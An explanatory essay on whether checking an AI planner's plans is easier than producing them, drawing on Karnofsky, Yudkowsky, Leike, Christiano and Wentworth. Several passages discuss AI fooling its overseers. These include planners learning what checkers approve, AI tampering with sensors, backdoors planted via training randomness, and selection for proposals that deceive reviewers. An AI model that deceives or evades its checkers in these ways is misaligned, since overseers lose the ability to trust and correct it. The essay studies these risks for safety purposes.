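# Is checking an AI plan's safety easier than generating a good plan?

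## What it means to find a plan and to check one

An AI system that plans a task does not have to carry it out. It can hand its plan to a person, who approves or rejects it. A plan here is a set of steps, with conditions attached, that someone or something is to carry out to reach a goal. The planner is the person or AI system that produces the plan, and the checker is the person, program or AI system that decides whether it may go ahead. Having a human check an AI's plan appeals to people who worry about very capable AI because it seems to give them the AI's planning ability while leaving the decision to people. It protects them only if the checker can judge plans that it could not have produced. That depends on the checking advantage, which is how much less effort or skill it takes to check a plan than to produce it. Researchers disagree about how large this advantage is, and some doubt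 that it exists for the plans that matter most.

### The tool AI exchange of 2012

Holden Karnofsky (2012) gave a well-known early defence of the arrangement in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, was assessing the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that hoped to make future AI safe by designing the AI's goals. He thought the institute had neglected a simpler option, which he illustrated with Google Maps. It plans routes far better than he does, but it only scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the user to follow it, change the settings or ignore it.

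Karnofsky distinguished a "tool" from an "agent" by the program's last step. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed set of data D. An agent then executes A, while a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including what A is, what it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions scored well. Programmers can usually separate the calculating from the executing, so he expected that even a machine much more intelligent than people could run as a tool. He also saw no reason to fear that it would deliberately deceive users, since it would not be programmed to choose what it displayed in order to maximise anything.

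Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied within months, and part of his reply concerned the summary. If Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, tells a player to move a pawn or lose the game, the full explanation is a tree of billions of move sequences. A planning system might likewise supply a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and people could not confirm for themselves that the protein folds as claimed. Requiring understandable plans did not reassure him, because the system would then choose its explanations for their effect on the reader. The protein example is now somewhat dated, since software such as AlphaFold predicts many folds from the sequence alone. But anyone using it relies on a second program to check the first, and a correct fold would still not show that the protein cures anything.

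### Three questions about one route

Finding a plan means producing one that meets a given requirement, while checking means deciding whether an existing plan meets it. Much depends on the requirement, which may be that the plan reaches its goal, is the best one available, or is safe. A plan is safe if carrying it out causes no unacceptable harm under any circumstances that may realistically arise.

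Suppose a van must leave a depot, visit 20 addresses and return, and its battery allows 200 kilometres. The planner has a table of the distances between every pair of places. There are 20 choices for the first stop, 19 for the next and so on, which makes 20! possible orders, or about 2.4 × 10^18. A computer that tried a billion orders every second would need about 77 years to try them all. A person with a calculator can check a proposed order in a few minutes by confirming that each address appears once, adding up the 21 distances and comparing the total with 200 kilometres.

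These figures overstate the advantage of checking a little, since no competent planner tries the orders one by one. A method from the 1960s, which builds long routes out of the best short ones, needs roughly 420 million steps for 20 stops. The University of Waterloo's *More Tours of South Korea* reports that a computer found the shortest walk around 383 mountain peaks in 0.88 seconds. The advantage of checking therefore depends on how much computation the best available planning method needs, rather than on the number of candidate plans.

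Now suppose that the proposed route comes to 187 kilometres and the checker has to decide whether it is the shortest. The sum shows that the van gets home, but not whether some other order comes to 186. To settle that, the checker has to rule out all the other orders. Exact solvers do so by splitting the orders into groups and calculating, for each group, a length that none of its routes can fall below. If all of these lengths are at least 187 kilometres, the proposed route is the shortest. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* gives a round trip of just over 178 days and a proof that no shorter one exists. A computer can add up the walking times of such a tour in a moment, but ruling out every shorter tour can take an enormous amount of work. For an earlier tour of 49,687 British pubs, the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*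 lists 557,271 subproblems and about 250 years of computer time, about 200 of them spent searching through the subproblems.

Adding up the distances can't show that a route is safe either, but for a different reason. The table contains all the facts needed to determine the shortest route, and the difficulty is the amount of work. But it leaves out facts that matter for safety, such as a bridge too low for the van, a hill road that ices over in January, or a driver who has already worked eleven hours. The checker first needs a specification, a precise statement of what counts as success or harm, and then some assurance that the route meets it in every condition that may realistically arise. One bad condition is enough to reject the route, so the checker can approve it only if there are none.

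### NP, coNP and certificates

"There is a route under 200 kilometres" and "there is no route shorter than this one" look like similar claims, but complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how work grows with the size of a problem, puts them in different classes. Its unit of "quick" is polynomial time: the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the length of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Stephen Cook, in *The P versus NP Problem*, the official description of the question for the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize, defines the class NP by way of checking. A problem L is in NP if there is a quick test R and a fixed number k such that, for every input w,

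w is a "yes" case of L ⇔ there is a y, no longer than |w|^k, for which R(w, y) holds.

For the van, w is the table of distances and the limit of 200, and y is an order of stops. R is the test that each stop appears once and that the total distance stays within the limit. The string y is a certificate, which is extra material supplied with an answer so that a checker can confirm it quickly. Every problem in P is also in NP, because the checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem from scratch.

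The class coNP contains the yes-or-no problems whose "no" answers have certificates that can be checked quickly. "Is this route the shortest?" is in coNP because a shorter route proves that the answer is no. Nobody knows a kind of certificate for its "yes" answers that is short in every case.

Cook's examples come from logic. The formula (P or Q or R) and (not-P or Q or not-R) and (P or not-Q or S) and (not-P or not-R or not-S) can be true, and a certificate for this is the setting where P and Q are true and R and S are false, which gives each bracket at least one true term. Whether a formula is true under every setting is a coNP question, and one setting that makes the formula false is enough to make the answer no. Four variables have 16 settings, and a hundred have about 1.3 × 10^30. Most theorists think that NP and coNP are different classes. Cook notes that they differ exactly when no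 system of formal proof has short proofs for all the formulas that are always true.

The more famous conjecture is that P differs from NP, so that some problems with quick checks have no quick solution. Most complexity theorists believe it, partly because programmers and engineers have searched for fast methods for decades without success, but it remains unproved. In November 2026 an Anthropic research model produced a claimed proof of an algebraic counterpart, but NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026) reports that the original question is still open. Twyman's newsletter post *Another AI Breakthrough* relays an unconfirmed claim in the other direction, of a much faster method for one well-known NP problem, but that would not settle the question either.

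Mathematical proof is the other familiar case of a quick check. The proof is the certificate, and a program can go through it line by line and reject any step that does not follow. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof, found with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The formal version is about 17 million lines long, and according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities around the proof-checking program Lean certified it within a day. Alpöge admits that he does not yet fully understand it. Checking therefore does not always require understanding, which weakens Yudkowsky's point wherever a plan's merits can be formally proved.

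Lean confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) explains, but a person still has to confirm that this statement correctly expresses the real problem. At the time of that article, nobody outside Alpöge's team had reported doing so. According to the International Business Times, two independent tools matched his statement to the one in Lean's standard library. They could do this because mathematicians had already stated the Riemann hypothesis exactly, which nobody has done for "this plan causes no unacceptable harm".

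The Riemann proof also shows that a claim that there is no exception can have a certificate that a machine checks easily. The conjecture that NP differs from coNP implies only that some such claims lack short certificates. John D. Cook gives examples from engineering mathematics in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*. Certain optimisation problems come with a certificate that a solution is the best one, so a phone can confirm what a powerful computer found. Sometimes a certificate can also establish that no solution exists.

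P ≠ NP, if true, implies less about checking plans than people sometimes assume. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly, and the conjecture is that some of these problems are hard to solve. It doesn't show that problems outside NP are easy to check, and some of those are provably very hard. For Presburger arithmetic, the theory of whole numbers under addition, Stephen Cook cites a proof that deciding whether a statement of length n is true takes, in the worst case, at least 2^(2^(cn)) steps for some constant c above zero. For other problems, such as whether an arbitrary program ever halts, no program answers every case correctly. Until someone specifies what counts as safe, checking a plan's safety isn't a problem in this technical sense and belongs to none of these classes.

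The P ≠ NP conjecture is also about how solving time grows with the size of the problem. In *Exact solutions to the traveling salesman problem*, William Cook complains of the popular belief that realistic cases can't be solved exactly, when the theory concerns what happens as the number of cities goes to infinity. Even if P ≠ NP, a fast method might still work on most inputs. P = NP wouldn't make every good plan easy to find, either. Stephen Cook imagines that computers could then design aeroplane wings, create physical theories and compose music, but only to the extent that someone can write an efficient test for recognising a good result.

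### Easier, and easy enough

"Checking is easier" can mean two things, neither of which implies the other. The relative claim is that checking a plan takes less work than finding it. The absolute claim is that checking is easy enough to rely on, given the checker's time and skill and how much error is tolerable.

The AI researcher Jason Wei gives several examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A Sudoku is slow to solve but trivial to check once completed, so the relative claim (checking is easier than finding) and the absolute claim (checking is easy) both hold. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, so the relative claim fails, but the absolute claim holds because a computer does either instantly. A new diet ("Eat only bison and broccoli") takes a moment to propose and years to test on a general population, so both claims fail.

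The remaining combination, in which checking is much easier than finding but still infeasible, matters most for advanced AI. The Riemann proof would be an example if Lean did not exist. A person who spent ten seconds on each of its 17 million lines would need about 24 working years to read it. That might well be less effort than finding the proof, which had eluded mathematicians for 167 years, but nobody could spend that long checking a plan before approving it. If a planner becomes a thousand times better while its checker becomes only a hundred times better, the claim that checking is easier than finding may look stronger than ever, because the checker would have no hope of finding such plans unaided. Yet the plans may have become too hard for it to judge.

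Whether checking is easy enough also depends on how much harm a wrongly approved plan would do. Suppose that one plan in a thousand would do serious harm and that the checker stops 90% of those. Out of 100,000 plans, 100 are harmful and the checker approves ten of them. A delivery firm might tolerate ten bad routes, but even one bad plan would be too many if its damage were irreversible, however much less work checking took than planning.

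Wei points out that effort spent in advance can improve the check. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of tests lets a programmer judge code without reading it. But someone has to write the key or the tests first, and for a new kind of plan, that may take most of the knowledge the checker hoped to do without.

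## The view that checking is much easier than producing

Some AI researchers believe that checking is much easier than producing in nearly every field, so people can hand hard problems to AI and still judge the results. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, applied this view to alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He wanted AI to produce most of the research while people concentrated on evaluating it and rejected whatever they could not evaluate rigorously. He acknowledged that this could help AI systems gain power over people, since the research would shape the next generation of AI. A proposal for aligning an AI is therefore a plan with very high stakes, and Leike was willing to let people judge such plans because of what he called a very general principle: "Evaluation is easier than generation."

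### Leike's evidence, domain by domain

Leike argues that checking is easier than producing, both for formal problems such as those in NP and in ordinary life. Spectators can tell who is ahead in a football match or a game of chess, although few could play at that level. Leike (2023) adds in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that if judging were as hard as playing, there would be no professional athletes, because nobody would know who was good.

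A scoreboard shows what has already happened under agreed rules, though, while someone approving a plan has to judge it in advance. In chess, anybody can see who has won a finished game, but Leike grants that evaluating a position well can be difficult. A person who could reliably say which of two positions was better would already be a strong player, since they could compare the positions after each legal move and pick the best.

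Consumer products are a closer match. Buyers can compare smartphones on battery life or how nice they are to hold, though almost none could build one. Leike's own counterexample is nutritional supplements, which often lack the promised benefits, contain too little of the active ingredient, or contain contaminants. Finding this out takes expensive laboratory equipment, so buyers can only take the pills and see how they feel, and the market is full of poor products. Someone checking a plan for hidden harm seems more like the supplement buyer than the phone buyer.

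He also points to employment. A firm can't spend as many hours assessing its staff as they spend working, yet it still decides whom to promote and whom to fire. If those assessments were uninformative, he argues, firms that skipped them would outcompete the rest. This is a reasonable argument that managers do better than chance, but they could do so and still miss a careful embezzler for years.

### Twelve hours of review for a thousand hours of work

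The most quantitative evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Leike estimates that a NeurIPS paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while its four reviews take three hours each, or roughly an eightieth of the writing time in total. He reports that in an experiment comparing different reviewing committees, the committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept or reject a paper, and 94% of the time on accepting papers rated for an oral or "spotlight" presentation. He calls this an incredibly high rate, and notes that the people who rate answers from OpenAI's models agree with one another only 70 to 80% of the time.

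Part of that agreement would arise by chance. Suppose each committee accepts a quarter of the submissions. Two committees that drew lots would then agree on 62.5% of them (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75). At 77% agreement they disagree on 23 papers in every 100, so each committee accepts 11 or 12 papers that the other rejects, nearly half of the 25 it accepts. Similarly, if the 94% figure counts all submissions and each committee picks one in twenty for the prominent slots, drawing lots would produce agreement of about 90%.

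Two committees can also agree and both be wrong. Suppose that every paper has a right verdict, and that both committees are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently. If each is right with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 77% agreement implies p ≈ 0.87. But reviewers in one field have similar training and probably overlook similar things, and both committees may accept the same fabricated result. With enough shared mistakes, they could agree 77% of the time and be right much less than 87% of the time.

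The NeurIPS figures support the fairly modest claim that a few hours of expert reading can reveal something real about the quality of months of work. Leike claims only that the principle holds for "the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS". If two committees vetted dangerous plans as consistently as the NeurIPS committees judged papers, each would probably approve many that the other would have stopped.

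Leike also has an argument that doesn't depend on reviewers. If alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to do, a person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and every AI developer would have to find the solution independently. Although this would be bad news, it doesn't make the sceptic's view false. But the sceptic does have to explain how scientists in other fields persuade one another.

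### Christiano's examples

Paul Christiano, who founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center, put the claim more strongly in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). Yudkowsky had argued that people could not verify the decisive actions that an AI might propose for making the world safe from other AI. Christiano thought this "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", because he believed that checking research and development is much easier than producing it in virtually every domain. The post gave little argument for this, but he listed examples in the comments when a reader asked for them.

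In theoretical computer science, he wrote, a mediocre researcher can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one. It is far easier for physicists to confirm that general relativity explains the known phenomena than it would have been for them to invent the theory. A buyer can run experiments on a graphics chip or a quantum computer to establish that it works. Software is easier to check than to write if the checker can use it, read clear explanations of it and see good tests. He expected the same of ideas in philosophy and alignment, though he accepted that other people's intuitions differ there.

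Christiano qualified his claim that checking is easier. In machine learning, he said, a reader needs more than a paper usually contains to check it, such as independent replications or access to the code. Many of his checks also rely on trying out a finished product, which doesn't help when trying it out is itself dangerous. Of his examples, the closest to approving a plan is judging a chip's design and manufacturing process before anyone has built the chip. He thought checking was almost certainly easier there too, but said he had less first-hand experience of it.

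Elsewhere he argued that hard cases may matter less than they seem to. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall, somebody could bring you one so close to six inches that you would need precision instruments, and perhaps a more exact definition of "tall", to decide whether it qualifies. But you could ask for a taller pile. Similarly, a checker doesn't need to judge every possible plan, because it can reject any plan whose safety isn't clear. This seems to answer much of the worry about obscure plans, provided that clear plans exist for the task and that plans which look clear really are.

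He also distinguished finding a flaw from confirming one. It may be extremely hard to tell whether a program has a security hole, since the flaw could be anywhere, but a checker can usually confirm a particular hole quickly if someone points to it. Christiano had looked at entries to a contest for innocent-looking code that hides malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly easily once someone had explained where they were. This is why both he and Leike hope AI critics will help human checkers.

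### How many bad plans a checker has to catch

Christiano claims that fraud has a meaningful probability of coming to light, not that checkers catch everything. Investigators often uncover fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, though they also miss plenty of it. He thinks a meaningful probability of detection is all we need to delegate work to AI.

A checker that catches only 30% of harmful plans might be enough. If a planner submits ten harmful plans, the chance that all ten pass is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so people will almost certainly learn that the planner can't be trusted. They can then stop using the planner or retrain it. On average, though, about two harmful plans will go through before the first catch.

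A better checker reduces this number but does not bring it to zero. Suppose a planner submits 1,000 plans, ten of them harmful, and the checker catches nine of the ten. Suppose also that each sound plan earns a firm £10,000 and each harmful plan costs it £1 million. Without a check, the 990 sound plans earn £9.9 million and the ten harmful ones cost £10 million, so the firm loses £100,000. With the check, it makes £8.9 million, minus the cost of checking. If a harmful plan costs more than £9.9 million, the firm loses money even with the check.

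The firm should also compare this with what it would do otherwise. Christiano remarked that if an error in a paper carried a death sentence, nobody would be competent to write papers either. If human planners would have produced two harmful plans in every thousand, one in every thousand is an improvement.

The firm's calculation doesn't apply to plans that would do irreversible damage, such as releasing a pandemic virus. For those, the checker has to be reliable on each plan it approves. The 90% may also be too high, since it assumes that harmful plans are no more likely to pass the check than the plans used to measure the checker. That assumption would fail if the planner had learned what the checker approves.

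AI makes the checker's job easier in one respect, because it can easily produce more plans. Leike argued in an online discussion that when checking AI-written alignment proposals, avoiding bad ones matters much more than keeping good ones, because more computing power will produce more good ones. If a stricter checker catches 99% of harmful plans but also rejects half of the sound ones, the planner has to submit 2,000 plans to get 990 sound ones approved, but on average only 0.2 harmful plans get through instead of one. This works only if being stricter removes more harmful plans. If the harmful plans that a less strict checker misses look exactly like sound ones, being stricter only rejects more plans at random, which leaves the approved set just as dangerous.

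In the same discussion, Leike said he thought people were unlikely to reject every bad alignment proposal on their own. He relied on a weaker claim, that people with AI help are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them.

### Verifier's law

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train an AI to solve it. The reason is that reinforcement learning trains a system by having it attempt a task many times, scoring each attempt, and making it more likely to repeat whatever scored well. A fast, accurate check gives the system far more useful feedback than a check that takes a year.

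Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on. Planning the van's route has all of them, at least when the requirement is to stay under 200 kilometres, but plan safety mostly lacks them.

| Property | A route under 200 km | A plan that causes no unacceptable harm |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | Only for some harms |
| A check takes seconds | Yes | Rarely, since some harms take years to appear |
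| A checker can judge many solutions at once | Yes | Only where someone has already written safety tests |
| The score closely tracks real quality | Yes | Loosely, since reckless plans often turn out fine |
| The checker can rank solutions | Yes, by distance | Only by rough estimates of risk |

Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates candidate solutions, scores them and builds on the best. It handles problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side one. Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem that has all five properties. He therefore predicts a "jagged edge" of ability, with AI far ahead of people on tasks that are easy to check and less impressive on others.

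Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks, or standard tests, that researchers have proposed. But he also observes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, which makes the record rather one-sided. It shows that AI masters tasks that are easy to check, but it is much weaker evidence of how slowly AI improves at other tasks, because researchers have few good ways to measure progress on them. Wei's term "proportional" is also less precise than it sounds, since he gives no unit for either quantity.

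If the law is roughly right, AI planners should excel first at plans that a computer can score quickly, such as routes and schedules, and later at plans whose merits take years to emerge. So a working checker will exist wherever AI planning is strongest, but it will score only what the developers chose to measure. A planner trained on distance will become very good at finding short routes without learning anything about icy roads. Planning could therefore improve very quickly while people remain no better at judging safety.

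*LLM verification* (2025) recommends making vague tasks more checkable by splitting the check into explicit criteria. Its examples include checking an infection-prevention plan against the relevant protocols and a tax return against each of the tax authority's rules. This makes the checker's work quicker and shows where a plan fails. But an infection-prevention plan that follows every protocol is only about as safe as the protocols are.

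### Exceptions that the optimists accept

Leike lists exceptions, which are tasks that are harder to check than to do. Writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a squiggle is your signature. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but telling whether some data is an encrypted picture of a dog is very hard. When he brought up cryptography in his 2023 talk, an audience member pointed out that digital signatures work the other way round, since anyone can verify one but only the holder of a secret key can easily produce it. Whether producing or checking is easier in these cases seems to depend on who has the relevant information. If a planner withholds crucial information about its plan, the checker is in the position of someone trying to identify the encrypted picture.

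Leike also accepts that inputs designed to fool the checker may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. He mentions that someone can plant a backdoor (a hidden weakness they can exploit later) in an AI model just by controlling the random numbers used in its training. An evaluator who had never heard of this trick would read the training code and find nothing wrong.

Code is also difficult to check when reviewers can't run it first because it might attack the computer it runs on. Leike thinks it could then be easier to rewrite the program from scratch than to find a hidden flaw in it.

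Leike discusses a similar problem with medicines. An AI might predict a new drug's effects on the body very accurately but be unable to explain its reasoning. People could test the drug in trials, but the trials would miss very slow side effects. He agrees that people, even with AI help, would not be better at evaluating such drugs than the AI was at designing them. In general, he would reject such work when the AI can't provide evidence, and accept losing some good work. This resembles Christiano's refusal to measure the borderline pile of sand, but the loss could be much greater when the rejected work is a cure.

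Leike held much the same view in July 2023, when he was co-leading an OpenAI team that aimed to align superintelligent AI within four years. He told Filan, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that alignment research is fundamentally easier to evaluate than to do, though that doesn't make it easy to evaluate. He also said that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was not much use for such research. So when he and Christiano made their case, there was very little AI-written research to check, and the two men's examples came almost entirely from work by humans.

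Christiano conceded more, in the same post as his claim. He wrote that an AI might tamper with the sensors people rely on, using facts so unfamiliar that people would not recognise the tampering even after studying the proposed actions for a very long time. Other bad actions might have no consequences that people could understand until many years later, when the world might be too complex for them to judge. He also said his claim about checking was not part of his central hopes for alignment. He was confident that people can judge research and engineering, but much less confident that they can judge everything an AI might propose to do.

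## The view that checking has no general advantage

After his concessions, Christiano still claims that people can judge research and engineering, even if they can't judge everything an AI might propose. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, rejects even this narrower claim. He thinks people delegate badly in most of ordinary life because they don't know what to check. Yudkowsky thinks people would be unable to check an AI's plan if it were powerful enough to make the world safe from other AI. Both accept that some things are easy to check, but they doubt that we can infer much from this about the work people most want from advanced AI.

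### A program that halts

Wentworth's shortest argument is a counterexample from computing. A program halts if it eventually stops. Writing a program that halts is trivial, since a single line that prints "hello" will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts.

The proof starts by assuming that a program H correctly reports, for any program and any input, whether the program halts on that input. A programmer could use H to write another program, D, which takes the text of a program p and uses H to find out whether p halts when given its own text. D then does the opposite, looping forever if H reports that p halts and stopping if H reports that p runs forever. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H reports about it. H is therefore wrong about D, so H can't exist.

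Wentworth concludes that the P ≠ NP conjecture supports a much weaker claim than people think, namely that checking is easier than finding among problems selected for being easy to check. He suspects that everyday experience has the same selection bias. People mostly delegate work they can check, since it is the easiest to outsource, and Leike's phone example could come from this biased sample. But people also buy supplements and hire lawyers without being able to judge their quality, so the bias can't be total.

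Christiano's remark about the pile of sand was a reply to this example. He imagined a customer asking for a program that halts and receiving one that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic. It halts only if those axioms contradict each other, which mathematicians don't expect but which the axioms themselves can't rule out. The customer can ask for another program without settling whether this one halts. Anyone who wants a program that halts will write one that obviously does. The Linux operating system has a similar policy for certain small programs that users load into its core. It rejects any that it can't show will finish, including some that would.

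Wentworth thought this works only if unclear cases turn up by accident. The checker has to be right about every program anyone might submit, and someone trying to get past it will look for programs that seem clear but aren't. Christiano relied on critics to point out such tricks, and the two disagreed about how often that would work.

A commenter objected on more technical grounds that complexity classes sort problems, not methods of proving answers, and that Wentworth had shown only that some methods of proof are hard to check. A checker that can choose its own method can always ignore the proof it receives and solve the problem from scratch, as it can for problems in P, so checking never has to take more work than finding a solution.

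This view is right in theory. Neither an AI nor a person can decide whether an arbitrary program halts, so neither has an advantage when both face the same program. But the planner chooses which plan to submit, and it could submit one that neither it nor the checker can show to be safe.

So the halting example does refute a universal law that checking is easier than producing. It is a weaker objection to delegation, because a checker that can reject unclear plans only needs a class of plans that it can recognise as safe and that includes some good enough for the task. Programs have such a class, by the theorem that a program must halt if every loop has a fixed limit on its repetitions. Nobody has a comparable theorem showing that a plan causes no unacceptable harm. The comparison with halting may also understate the difficulty of checking plans. A program that halts has a certificate, the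 number of steps it takes, which a checker can confirm by running the program for that long. No system of certificates covers every program that runs forever, and the claim that a plan will never cause unacceptable harm is more like the claim that a program never halts.

### Proposals that look good

Wentworth raised a related objection in 2022, in the discussion under Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment*, which proposes building an AI just good enough to help produce better alignment techniques. He argued that if developers select AI-written proposals that look promising to a reviewer, they also select the ones that fool the reviewer.

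He supported this with a counting argument. Of all possible ten-page documents, some would look to a reviewer like good alignment proposals. Requiring that they actually be good adds a complicated condition, and each such condition shrinks the set exponentially. Another participant illustrated the argument with invented numbers. If 2^200 documents look promising and 2^100 of those are correct, a random promising document has about a one in 10^30 chance of being correct. Further study would help but might not help enough. If 2^150 of them would still convince an expert who had thought for five years, the odds would be about one in 10^15.

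Christiano objected that the count applies equally to human authors. It would imply that nearly everything people write to look like good alignment work is persuasive and wrong, which he thought was only partly true. Wentworth replied that human authors can inspect and trust the thinking behind their own proposals, whereas a reviewer of an AI's proposal sees only the output.

The count alone doesn't settle much, because nobody draws proposals at random. The odds that a proposal is correct depend on how the planner searches. If it reasons towards what is true and then writes that down, most of its proposals could be correct, even though the set of correct proposals is tiny. If developers trained it only on whether reviewers approved, the count is a better guide. Christiano thought that fooling the reviewer is obviously easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short, but that doing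 good work quickly becomes easier when the evaluation is long and well-informed critics point out flaws.

Wentworth and Christiano also disagreed about why some fields are easier to check. Wentworth said that mathematics, physics and computer science are easier because they have robust formulations of their main concepts, and that even in physics, evaluation is not easy where such formulations are missing. He thought alignment does not have them yet. Christiano answered that people can recognise a robust formulation much more easily than they can come up with one, and that "recognition is not trivial" is a different claim from "recognition is as hard as generation".

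Christiano's distinction depends on what counts as part of the check, as an example from cryptography shows. A participant in the same discussion guessed that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that went into learning to recognise a good cipher, given what cryptographers already knew about attacks. Nobody has proved that AES is secure. Christiano still had no doubt that recognising a good cipher is easier than designing one. Both could be right, since Christiano was comparing the work on a single cipher, while the participant was including the decades of study needed to recognise a good one. Nobody will have done that kind of study for a new kind of plan.

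### Not knowing what to look for

Wentworth's other main argument doesn't depend on the planner fooling anyone. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he describes looking around his house at things he has bought, including a keyboard, a desk and a refrigerator. He believes that if he picked one at random and researched it deeply, he would usually find it bad in ways that made his life worse and that he would have paid to fix. He would have missed these flaws when he bought it because he didn't know what to look for, so the manufacturer had no reason to fix them.

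Ergonomics is his clearest case. His neck often got sore at desks, and he eventually realised that the chair and screen forced it into an awkward angle. He hadn't noticed because he adjusted to the angle automatically and the pain came much later. A buyer can sit in a chair for a minute and confirm that it is comfortable, but learns only after months whether it causes pain.

Wentworth's refrigerator example raises a deeper difficulty. He says he couldn't write a precise test for whether a refrigerator is the best one for him by his own long-term values. If an AI gave him a mathematical proof that it was, he couldn't tell whether the proof's assumptions about those values were correct. A commenter replied that this has nothing to do with complexity classes, because choosing a refrigerator isn't a defined computational problem. That seems right, and it makes the argument more relevant to plans.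 More computing power would help a checker that had a specification but too little time much more than one that didn't know what to specify.

The most developed example is a portable air conditioner. In *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Wentworth described the top-rated new one on Amazon, which had 4.7 stars out of five and only four one-star reviews out of 104. It takes in air from the room, moves heat from one stream to another, blows the cool stream back and pushes the hot stream out of the window through a hose. Outdoor air then leaks into the house to replace it. A second hose that drew in outdoor air to carry the heat away would avoid this, but Wentworth found no review that mentioned the problem. He concluded that people fix only the problems they notice, so a slow rise in AI ability would not by itself give them a chance to correct the worst ones.

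Christiano thought the machine was a reasonable trade of efficiency for convenience. He estimated the share of the cooling lost through leaks as

(outdoor temperature − indoor temperature) / (exhaust temperature − indoor temperature),

since each batch of air leaves at the exhaust temperature and outdoor air replaces it. At 38°C outdoors, 21°C indoors and 54°C at the exhaust, the machine loses about half its cooling. In typical use he expected a loss of 25 to 30%. He added that the official efficiency rating probably counted the leaks already, and that it was jarring to see someone trust a clever argument over the reported experience of so many buyers.

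Wentworth then read the rules behind the rating and found that 80% of the weight goes to a test in which the outdoor air is less than 2°C warmer than the room, so leaks hardly matter. Christiano agreed that this was too generous to one-hose machines, though he thought the error was modest. The rating is a check that experts carry out for buyers, and its designers had chosen conditions that mostly hid the flaw.

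Wentworth also tested his own air conditioner with a second hose made of cardboard. In *Preregistration* (2022), he said he would measure how far the room stayed below the outdoor temperature. He gave about an 80% chance that the second hose would widen this gap by more than half, and his best guess was that the gap would double. Christiano's estimate implied an increase of 33 to 43%. In *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022), Wentworth reports that the gap grew by 10% with the fan on low and 19% with it on high, less than either estimate.

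Wentworth then argued that he had measured the wrong thing. Even with the machine off, the room stayed about 7°C cooler than outdoors, probably because of cooler rooms next door. Compared with that baseline, the machine on its high setting cooled the room by 1.4°C with one hose and 2.8°C with two. When Wentworth put the measured temperatures into Christiano's formula, it also implied a large gain, from 75% to 180%, because the exhaust was much cooler than Christiano had guessed. Wentworth concluded that a second hose costing at most $20 would roughly double the performance of a machine costing $300 to $500. He warned readers to be suspicious of this analysis, since he had chosen it after seeing the results.

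One commenter who had shipped consumer products pointed out that the one-hose air conditioner had cooled the room to about 19°C on a hot day, which is all that most buyers want. Shops also sell two-hose models, but many people still choose the cheaper one-hose kind.

The experiment used one machine in one room, so it can't show how common such flaws are, but it does show how easily a careful checker can pick a poor test. Two people who understood the physics agreed in advance on a measurement that mostly missed the effect they were arguing about. Someone assessing an AI's plan also has to choose tests, and taking more care in running a test doesn't make up for choosing the wrong one.

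But the example favours the optimists on the relative claim. Wentworth spotted the flaw in a product photograph, and designing and manufacturing a better machine would have taken him far more work. A commenter who shares Christiano's view raised this objection to the whole argument, writing that hidden flaws in a refrigerator don't matter unless creating a better refrigerator from scratch would be easier than noticing them. Another commenter repeated Leike's point about smartphones, using water bottles and pepper grinders as examples.

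Wentworth answered that people can easily outsource the properties they can check, but that these rarely include everything that matters to them. However, the commenters were defending the relative claim that checking is easier than generating, while he was attacking the absolute claim that checking is easy. Some readers complained that he had blurred the two, and that Christiano had never held that checking is generally easy. The relative claim is usually enough for a buyer of household goods, since a flawed refrigerator is better than none, but it is not enough for AI plans, because a plan with a hidden catastrophic flaw is worse than no plan.

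### Points 28 to 30 of Yudkowsky's list

Yudkowsky makes his case in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. The list is on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. Christiano made his claim about checking research and development in his response to this list.

Yudkowsky assumes that someone will have to use AI to carry out a "pivotal act", an action big enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. He uses it only to indicate roughly how much power the task would take, and doesn't advocate it.

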